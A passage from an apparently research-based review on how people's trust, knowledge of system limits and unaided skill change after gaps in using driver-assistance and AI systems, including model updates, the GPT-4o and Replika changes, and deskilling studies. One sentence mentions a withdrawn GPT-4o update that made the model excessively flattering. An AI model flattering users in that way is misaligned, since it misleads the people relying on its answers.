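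The people who were most uncomfortable the first time were generally the most uncomfortable the second time. The correlation was 0.71 for the city drives, which were identical, and 0.82 for the truck drives, although the car came much closer to the truck in the second year. Average discomfort in the city also followed nearly the same course both times. People who trusted automated cars more at the start tended to report less discomfort, most clearly in the city.

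Beggiato and colleagues conclude that one successful ride did not make people more comfortable a year later. People may have returned to their starting level during the long gap, or the first ride may never have made them more comfortable. A second city drive on the same day would have shown whether their comfort had improved at all.

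## Forgotten limits and systems that changed in the meantime

Even if the hire-car driver's trust has not changed by October, they may have forgotten where the lane steering fails, or a software update may have changed where it fails. The dashboard may not show either problem.

### Limits that drivers read about but never met

In their 2013 simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: a correct one, an idealised one that left out the situations the system couldn't handle, or a wrong one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway with the same system three times within six weeks.

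Participants also worked on a visually demanding side task as they drove. The researchers used the pace of this work to measure how alert people were to the system's limits, since drivers who expect trouble can be expected to put such a task aside. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the results.

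| Description | Trust over the three drives | Alertness to the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the side task when a known problem could arise |
| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after meeting a problem once |
| Wrong, with added problems | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were less alert to the added problems by the second drive |

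The three groups' mental models converged on that of the correctly informed group. Drivers tended to stop including problems they had read about but not encountered. This was sensible for the group given the wrong description, because the warnings were false. The experiment therefore can't show that people forget real limits.

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), a road study, comes closer. Fifteen drivers, all new to adaptive cruise control (ACC), read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. The limits they read about were real this time, but they did not encounter all of them on the route.

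Trust and learning followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings roughly the same proportional gain. If a driver's first attempt at a setting takes 10 seconds and each doubling cuts the time by a fifth, the second attempt takes 8 seconds, the fourth 6.4 and the eighth about 5, so most of the change comes early. In the road study, trust levelled off at the fifth drive, about three and a half hours in, and did not decline afterwards. Over the same two months, drivers tended to forget the limits they had not met, and so lost some of their reasons for caution.

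### What this implies for a full stop

These drivers kept using the system but went a long time without meeting a particular limit, much as plant operators can go years without starting up a plant they watch every day. Whether people also forget limits while they are not driving at all depends on why these drivers forgot them, and there are two plausible reasons.

The drivers may have forgotten what they read, as people forget most of what is in a manual. If so, drivers who stop driving entirely should forget at least as much, because nothing reminds them.

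Alternatively, drivers may have drawn a conclusion from their experience. Suppose a driver reads that the system can lose track of motorcycles and thinks there is a 50% chance that this is a problem on the daily route. If it is, the driver expects to see it on one drive in five. After ten drives over two months without incident, the driver should put the chance at only about 10%. That estimate is reasonable for the daily route, but it is dangerous to rely on it anywhere else. A driver who leaves the car in the garage for those two months has no new evidence and should still put the chance at 50%. If this explanation is right, not driving at all would preserve knowledge of a limit the driver has never encountered better than driving without incident would.

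The road study can't distinguish these explanations because all 15 people kept driving. Researchers could separate them by having everyone read the manual, letting half drive an uneventful route for two months while the other half don't drive, and testing both groups before anyone drives again. If the people who didn't drive remember more, uneventful driving is causing the forgetting.

Many returning users have had both trouble-free use and a long break. The hire-car driver reads about a limit in April, has a week of smooth driving that makes it seem unimportant, and then has six months to forget it. Drivers are probably less likely to forget limits they have encountered. The Dutch drivers who saw a car drift on a bend were still wary of bends two weeks later, though that is much shorter than six months.

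### Owners who learned about limits by meeting them

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. They tested the owners' understanding of the system six times over about six months. Fifteen of the test's 23 questions were about limits, such as whether the system reacts to a tyre lying in the road. Scores rose, mostly because owners learned more about the limits, which seems at first to contradict the road study.

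The difference probably comes from what each group knew at the start. Beggiato's drivers had just read the manual and had knowledge to lose, while many of the owners knew little and could only gain. The owners also drove wherever they liked, so they must have met a wider range of situations than people repeating one route. The tests may have helped too, since each one presented the owners with the same limits again.

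According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study (2022), owners who started with good knowledge improved, but those who started with poor knowledge did not, and some of them scored lower at the end than at the beginning. The researchers worry most about a subgroup of owners who knew little but were highly confident. These owners would probably be the hardest to help after a break, because people who are sure of an answer have no reason to look it up.

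Carney and colleagues measured learning during ownership, not forgetting during a gap in use. But they asked owners every week how many miles they had driven with the system on, so their records might show whether those who left it off for several weeks forgot some of what they had learned.

The kinds of limits a driver encounters can matter more than how long they drive. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) put 16 new users through four simulator sessions about a week apart. All of them encountered routine challenges, such as a slow vehicle ahead, and some also encountered rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The drivers who saw only routine events needed all four sessions to reach the understanding that the others had after one. The drivers who saw rare events also trusted the system less and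 found the drives more demanding, which may be worth accepting if they learn where the system fails.

Pradhan and colleagues tested people only after each drive, so the scores can't isolate any forgetting during the week between sessions. With so few drivers, the comparison between the groups is also rough.

*The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes an earlier experiment with 78 drivers. Researchers used screening and training to create one group with a weak understanding of adaptive cruise control and one with a strong understanding. When the system reached its limits, drivers in the weak group responded later and came closer to a collision. These drivers had never known the limits well. People who have forgotten them might do better, because a near miss could remind them,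 but the near miss would itself be dangerous.

### Reminding people of what they have not met

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, for instance through a tutoring program on the car's display. Neither of their studies tested such reminders, but the 78-driver experiment offers some indirect support, since a modest amount of information produced large differences in understanding and then in driving.

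Drivers need reminders most about the limits they have not met, because experience takes care of the others. Unfortunately, these are also the reminders that drivers are most likely to dismiss. The group with the wrong description in 2013 had stopped watching for its false problems by the second drive, and a driver who has never met a real limit has no way to tell the two apart. A reminder just before an unfamiliar situation might therefore work better than the same list every three months. (What a system should show a person at the moment of return is a separate design problem.)

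The 2013 results suggest that manufacturers lose little trust by telling drivers about their products' failings, though they may hesitate to do so. Too many warnings lowered trust only at the start, while problems that drivers had not been told about lowered it throughout. Drivers who have forgotten a limit may react like those who never heard of it. If so, a reminder would protect their trust as well as their safety, but nobody has tested this on people returning from a gap.

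### When a better system makes the pair worse

Reminding people of a system's old limits doesn't help if the system has new ones. People learn when they can accept a system's output without checking it, and an update can change those cases without warning. An update that makes a system more accurate on average can therefore still lower the joint performance of system and user, if the new version fails where the old one was right.

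In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, which Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, quotes. The compatibility of an update is the share of the old version's correct recommendations that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose an AI reads 100 invoices a day for a clerk, 80 printed and 20 handwritten. The old version reads all the printed ones correctly and all the handwritten ones wrongly. The clerk has learned this, and so accepts the printed ones unchecked and reads the handwritten ones personally. The clerk gets 18 of those 20 right, which brings the total to 98 correct invoices out of 100.

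The company then installs a version that reads 85 invoices correctly. If it still reads every printed invoice correctly, along with five handwritten ones, *C* is 80/80, or 1, and the clerk's habits still work. If it instead reads 15 handwritten invoices correctly and fails on ten printed ones in foreign currencies, it is just as accurate overall, but *C* is 70/80, or 0.875. The clerk accepts the ten new mistakes and gets no benefit from the better handwriting recognition, because the clerk redoes the handwritten invoices anyway.

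| Version | What the clerk checks | AI alone | AI and clerk together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | All 20 handwritten invoices | 80 | 98 |
| New, compatible | All 20 handwritten invoices | 85 | 98 |
| New, incompatible | All 20 handwritten invoices | 85 | 88 |
| New, incompatible | Handwritten and foreign-currency invoices | 85 | 97 |
| Old | Only 10 handwritten invoices | 80 | 89 |
| New, incompatible | Only 10 handwritten invoices | 85 | 86.5 |

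The last two rows describe a clerk who comes back from six months' leave having forgotten half of the old limit. Forgetting alone loses nine points and the incompatible update alone loses ten, but the two together lose only 11.5, because the new version happens to be good at the invoices the clerk has forgotten to check. An update without that strength could make the combined loss larger.

For a person who keeps to old habits, the joint score is

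*J* = *aC* + (1 − *a*)*h*

where *a* is the old version's accuracy and *h* is the person's own accuracy on the cases they check. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88. The new version's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. Until the clerk's habits change, only compatibility matters.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which participants made 150 decisions with an AI's advice. After the 75th decision, the researchers replaced the AI with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The team's performance rose after compatible updates but fell after incompatible ones, although the AI had improved by the same amount in both cases. Performance then settled again as people learned where the new version failed.

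The update came in the middle of continuous use, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a gap, which could make matters worse in at least two ways. Participants had 75 further decisions in quick succession to discover the new errors, whereas someone who uses a system twice a year might need years to see as many cases. Someone returning after a long absence may also meet several updates at once. A developer who tests each version against the previous one could find every change acceptable and never notice how much the latest version differs from the one a returning user remembers.

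But a long absence could help if it makes people doubt their habits. A clerk who has forgotten which invoices were safe to accept may check everything for a week and find the currency problem quickly.

Developers can easily produce incompatible updates by accident. In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues found that training a model on more data could make it more accurate but incompatible with its predecessor. They proposed penalizing new mistakes during training, which raises compatibility but somewhat lowers accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, and reports that some methods improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average but worsened it for some users.

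Even a user who notices a difference may not know how to interpret it. Hatherley, a philosopher, gives the example of a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be the right one, and the doctor can't find out from the system why its output changed. Hatherley calls this "update opacity" and argues that it makes people slower to correct their mental models. Tired users may assume that the latest version is best. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI after updates that made it perform worse.

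One remedy is an "update card" that lists what has changed, including new weaknesses. Hatherley doubts that such general facts would help a doctor decide about a particular patient, and points out that developers often neglect their documentation. For someone returning after a year, the card would also have to compare the current version with the one they last used. A card could easily cover the clerk's problem with a simple rule, "check foreign-currency invoices", but many changes in a medical AI are not that simple.

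### Assistants that changed between visits

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many people found that the model they had been using was gone. After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back within days as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from that week and the days after it.

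About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an attachment to it. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks, working out how to phrase requests, and building routines around its answers. One called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". These users could still operate ChatGPT, but part of their skill applied only to GPT-4o.

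The posts are weak evidence of how many people had this problem. They came from 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag, and users who adapted quickly had no reason to post. Lai also warns that people write for an audience and may exaggerate. Most of these users had not stopped using ChatGPT, so their reactions show the effect of a changed system, not of disuse. The days without GPT-4o were a short period of disuse for that model, but nobody tested users' skill or trust before and after.

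Users can also be wrong about what has changed. Many described the newer models as cold or robotic, but the title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study that set out to measure this complaint, suggests that they were wrong about the difference. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, in which some people mourned a friend and others complained of weaker reasoning or uneven performance. A change in tone is obvious from the first reply, but a user might take weeks to notice that a model now makes mistakes in a kind of calculation it used to get right, which matters more to someone who relies on the answer.

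Even a model's name is a poor guide to how it will behave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened to GPT-4o while OpenAI still offered it. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made the model excessively flattering. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A person who used GPT-4o in March and again in October would have seen the same name both times, but some of the October answers could have come from a different model.

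The companion chatbot Replika changed even more abruptly. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic roleplay, and the chatbot began to respond to advances by changing the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 a day, and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which Replika users expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5.

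In March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version. The posts end before then, so we can't tell from them whether users trusted the restored chatbot as they had before. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. If the update made the companion cold, the average was 51 without an offer to restore the old version and 39 with one. If the companion stayed the same, the offer raised the average from 8 to 16. The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder whether something had changed.

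In another experiment, people imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. They rated it as more capable, but also as less like the original than people who imagined no change did. Both experiments measured reactions to a story, but they suggest that users can notice an improvement, welcome it and still feel that they are dealing with a different system. For someone returning to a system that gives advice, that feeling could be a useful reason to check the system's work before relying on old habits.

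Keeping the old version of a system available spares people from relearning, but old versions rarely stay available for long. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Someone who didn't use ChatGPT in January or February would have missed both the warning and the last chance to compare the old model with its replacement.

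## What people can do when the AI is taken away

People who lose access to an AI system must immediately rely on their unaided skill, which may have weakened while the AI did part of the work. Most studies of this tested people within minutes of losing the AI, or on days when they happened not to have it, so they show what people can do at the start of a gap. Two of the studies below, one of doctors and one of people judging news stories, also tested people after weeks or months and so provide some evidence about recovery.

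When people lose automation they have used for a long time, their loss of skill can be obvious at once. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila's research team found that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Studies of AI have covered much shorter periods of use, and their results conflict.

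### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected adenomas on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports their results. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%) for colonoscopies they did without the AI. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

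Each doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scientific American, they had the AI on some days but not on others, so the study measured how they performed without it during a period when they were still using it regularly. The study does not show whether their detection rate would have recovered during a month without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises published objections to the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

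A change in the mix of patients could produce a fall like this. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are at high risk, and doctors working without the AI find adenomas in 40% of them and in 17% of the rest, or 28.5% overall. If the clinic then uses the AI mainly for high-risk patients, so that they make up only a quarter of those examined without it, the unaided rate drops to about 23% even though no doctor has got worse.

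However, the differences that the Polish researchers recorded do not seem to explain their result. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the odds of finding an adenoma fell by just over a quarter. Adjusting for other factors gave a ratio of 0.69, a slightly larger fall. If a change in patients caused the fall, it must involve something the researchers did not record. Other changes over the six months, including the season, could also have caused it.

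The objection about the other two measures is weaker than it seems, because doctors find advanced growths less often than adenomas in general. Detecting a fall therefore takes more patients, and a fall that is not statistically significant may still be real.

The missing inspection times matter more, because doctors who look for as long as before but find less have probably lost some skill, while doctors who hurry may be as skilled as ever. The Polish researchers suggest that regular exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which would mean they take less care rather than that they have lost skill.

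Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect, but that people who use AI should know they risk losing some of their skills.

### Doctors who gave up the AI for months

A Norwegian trial came closer to a real gap in AI use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after giving it up. The average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one in the AI phase for experienced doctors, and about six months after for the others. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies during this gap in AI use.

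The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not do significantly worse after using the AI than before, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. Their odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the low end of that interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%.

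An average over a whole phase could also hide a temporary loss. If a doctor missed more polyps in the first two weeks without AI and then recovered, the average over 100 or more colonoscopies would barely change. Long tests hid forgetting in the same way among the Delft novices who flew a simulated airliner.

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but apparently learned little from it. As a group they still had over half of that gain in the last phase, mostly because the mix of doctors had changed. Three of the seven, whose detection rates were below average from the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. If every doctor had simply gone back to their original rate, this change would have raised the group's rate from 31.9% to about 35.8%, close to the 36.3% observed. A group's detection rate can therefore easily change because of who does the colonoscopies,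 even if nobody's skill has changed.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Doctors may become less careful when the AI is available on some days and not others, then readjust after months without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

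### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Neither colonoscopy study assigned doctors to AI at random. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,222 people to work with or without AI across three online experiments, but the tasks were much simpler and people worked for only 10 to 15 minutes.

In experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half of the people had a chatbot beside the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then did the last three problems without the chatbot. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

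Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people and a better check on their initial ability. In experiment 3, 201 people answered questions about short texts. They answered the first five with or without the chatbot, then the last three alone. The table shows the results for the last three problems. The final column is the share of problems solved divided by the share not skipped.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Correct when attempted |
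|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | Had the chatbot | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| 1, fractions | Never had it | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2, fractions | Had the chatbot | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| 2, fractions | Never had it | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3, reading | Had the chatbot | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| 3, reading | Never had it | 89% | 1% | 90% |

In all three experiments, people who had just lost the chatbot solved significantly fewer problems than people who had never had it. They also skipped more, although in experiment 2 that difference could easily be due to chance.

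Experiment 1 almost certainly exaggerates the effect because of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The check removed 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with it.

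This could explain the whole difference between the groups. If both groups began with the same share of people who would have failed the check without help, about 44 of the 185 people analysed in the chatbot group were such people. Suppose those 44 solved none of the final problems, and the other 141 did as well as the people who never had the chatbot. The group would then have solved about 56% of the problems, close to the 57% it actually solved. Some of the 44 probably solved a problem or two, so the chatbot may have done some harm, but experiment 1 can't show how much.

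In experiment 2, everyone first did three easy problems alone, and Liu and colleagues used these to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.2 standard deviations. It was about the same size, 78% against 85%, among people who got all three easy problems right. Experiment 2 gives the most reliable estimate of the effect on arithmetic. The 13-point difference in reading is less certain because that experiment was much smaller.

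### The people who asked for answers

After experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of the chatbot group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The answer-seekers did worst, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as those who had never had the chatbot. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that asking for hints is harmless or that asking for answers is harmful. In the table, people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the comparison group, even though both groups had worked alone. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Likewise, some of the answer-seekers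 were probably weaker or less interested from the start.

The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the groups began with similar skill and motivation. But three easy problems are a crude test of either, and Liu and colleagues accept that this part of their evidence does not establish cause and effect.

### Lost skill or lost patience

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, so the share solved depends on whether people could do a problem and whether they tried it. The final column of the earlier table helps separate the two. In experiment 2, if people who lost the chatbot had skipped as rarely as the others but been no more accurate on the problems they tried, they would have solved about 73% instead of 71%. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly two points of the six-point gap between the groups, and wrong answers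 account for the other four. In the reading experiment, skipping accounts for just under half of the gap.

This division is only approximate. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, because a wrong guess carried no penalty. But a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions also has a reason to skip, and someone who has lost patience may type a careless answer instead of skipping.

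Even the wrong answers do not necessarily mean that anyone lost a skill. People without the chatbot had just practised on 11 or 12 problems. They had already attempted one of the three final fraction problems by hand, because an identical problem was in the practice set, while many people in the other group had only copied its answer. Chatbot users may have kept the ability they started with but missed practice that improved the other group's. Scientific American describes a similar result from the AI company Anthropic, which gave 52 software engineers a coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the rest. They had learned less, but the quiz does not show that they had forgotten anything.

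Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, they may feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They may also have had too little chance to find out what they can do by themselves.

The explanations predict different outcomes after a gap in AI use. Impatience might wear off after a few days of ordinary work, but a person who missed practice will still lack it a month later unless they make up for it. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

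### When losing the AI did no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm after removing an AI assistant. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business by finding the cause of the problem in a report and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions without it, including one from the boss about the root cause.

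The assistant greatly improved people's emails. Afterwards, people with less education who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the questions than similar people who had not. For people with more education, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

This is compatible with Liu's results because the questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so anyone who had read the assistant's diagnosis only had to remember it. In Liu's experiments, people had to solve mostly new problems. Cruces and colleagues say that some of the benefit "carried over", but do not claim that people had learned a lasting skill.

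Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the questions than those who rushed, although the two groups' emails were about equally good. As in Liu's experiment, though, people chose how much effort to make, so the extra effort may not have caused the higher scores.

The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested people before they had any help, which helps to distinguish losing a skill from gaining less of one. The 124 participants arranged six objects according to a set of clues. In the middle phase, some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal the position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned who had this option and whether each request took fewer or more points.

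| Help in the middle phase | Improvement from first phase to last (correct positions per minute) | Time per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups started at about two correct positions a minute and improved a great deal. In the last phase, when nobody had help, they were equally accurate, but people who had earlier had cheap help were slower. They also seem to have improved less than people who had had none, though the evidence for this is weak. If the researchers had tested people only at the end, they might have described the slower group as having lost skill, when it had become much faster than at the start.

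The same experiment shows why employers should not judge people's unaided skill by their assisted work. The researchers used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last one. Their predictions were 0.22 correct positions a minute, or about 6%, too high for people who had asked for help, and 0.15 too low for people who had not.

The Argentine and logic-puzzle experiments paid people for correct answers after the AI was taken away, and neither found a loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues' experiments did not, so people lost no money by giving up. Some of the deficit in those experiments might disappear if people had a reason to try. The tasks differed in many other ways, so a fair test would have to vary the payment within a single experiment. Doctors looking for cancer already have a reason to try, but they may not notice that they are being less careful.

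### Persuading people to ask for less

If asking for answers causes the harm, people who ask for fewer should do better alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six without help. The AI assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the full answer.

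After each problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both feedback and points, and another had no AI.

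| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People given the AI alone did slightly worse on the test than people without it, but the difference was not significant. It was in the same direction as the six-point difference in Liu's second experiment, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include an effect that large. Maier and colleagues suggest that people asked for fewer answers because they had to request them explicitly. Fewer than 40% of the people given the AI alone ever asked for an answer, whereas 61% of Liu's chatbot group used it mainly for answers. Maier's participants also knew that a test without AI was coming, which may have encouraged them to practise.

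Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores. Offering points did not reliably do either. People who could earn points used the assistant less overall, but full answers still made up most of the help they requested. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for a full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, while people with feedback did so 56% of the time.

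This is better evidence that asking for answers does harm than comparisons between people who chose to ask and people who did not, because the researchers decided at random who received feedback. It is still not strong, because the improvement in test scores was significant only in a one-sided test, and the ordinary 95% interval just includes no effect. Feedback may also have helped for another reason, such as making people think harder about each problem. People who received it did about as well as those who had no AI, so it may have prevented a small loss, but it did not make practice with the assistant more effective than practice without it.

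### Two weeks between sessions

All these experiments tested people minutes after they lost the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) brought people back after two weeks and again after four. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, before judging new items alone. The analysis includes 67 of the 105 people who started.

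The sessions therefore included a test when people returned, before they used the system again. Most research on gaps in use lacks such a test. The table compares scores in the last session with those in the first.

| When people judged the items alone | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | Down 6.8 points, not significant |
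| Later in the session, after using the chatbot | Down 15.3 points, significant |

Rani and colleagues conclude that there was "some recovery between sessions". In their view, using the chatbot made people temporarily dependent or tired, and most of the effect had worn off two weeks later. If they are right, the loss researchers see right after removing an AI would be a poor guide to a person's skill in the second week of a ban.

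The evidence for recovery is weak. Only one of the two falls was significant, but that does not mean they differed from each other. The difference between them is 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 21 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so the true difference could be zero. The smaller fall could itself be as large as 15 points. Rani and colleagues tested only how each kind of score changed from its own level in week 0, not whether scores rose from the end of one session to the start of the next, which would measure recovery directly.

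The study also had no group that did the same sessions without the chatbot. People may have grown bored with judging news items and become more careless near the end of each 40-minute session. They were also free to use other chatbots during the two weeks, so they had a break from this chatbot but not necessarily from AI.

The participants' average accuracy without the chatbot fell over the month, but their impressions would not have revealed this. During that time, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to believing that it was teaching them to spot false news.

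### The retest that nobody has run

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use an AI system, took it away, and tested them both immediately and after days or weeks without any AI. Such an experiment would show whether the deficit seen when the AI is first taken away lasts.

Researchers could build on Liu's second experiment. They would randomly assign people to practise with or without a chatbot, then test half of each group immediately and the other half two weeks later. Other researchers have paid ChatGPT users to stop using it for the same length of time. Each person should take only one final test, because a test is also practice. Paying for correct answers in half of the tests would help show whether people had lost skill or patience.

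If people who had used the chatbot were behind at first but level with the others two weeks later, the cause was probably temporary, such as impatience or the surprise of losing the chatbot. If they were still behind, they had probably missed practice that helped the others. Because people usually forget some of what they don't use, the group that practised alone would also lose some of its skill over the two weeks. The gap could therefore shrink because that group got worse, so the researchers would have to look at both groups' scores as well as the gap.

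An experiment like this would have to be large, because the deficit in Liu's second experiment was only 0.2 standard deviations. Even without varying the payment, researchers would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, more than 3,000 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that the deficit had disappeared completely. That is over twice as many as in Liu's three experiments together. Fewer would be enough if researchers tested ability thoroughly at the start, or if months of AI use turned out to have a larger effect than ten minutes.

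Some of the data needed to test whether doctors' detection rates dip and then recover after they stop using AI already exist. Pedersen and colleagues recorded when each colonoscopy took place, and ten of their 13 doctors did at least 40 after giving up the AI. The researchers could compare those ten doctors' first 20 colonoscopies with their next 20. The result would be rough with so few doctors, but a dip followed by a recovery would suggest that hospitals should watch detection rates most closely in the first weeks after an AI system fails.

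## ChatGPT users who stopped for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The experiment was mainly about people's social lives, but the last survey, two weeks after the experiment ended, also asked how much they were using AI.

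### Why both groups stopped

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity. The sample probably left out some of the most dependent users, because they would not have given up AI for that amount.

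A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal any use on a phone. It couldn't detect other assistants on other devices, so the researchers asked participants about those. Among people who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied.

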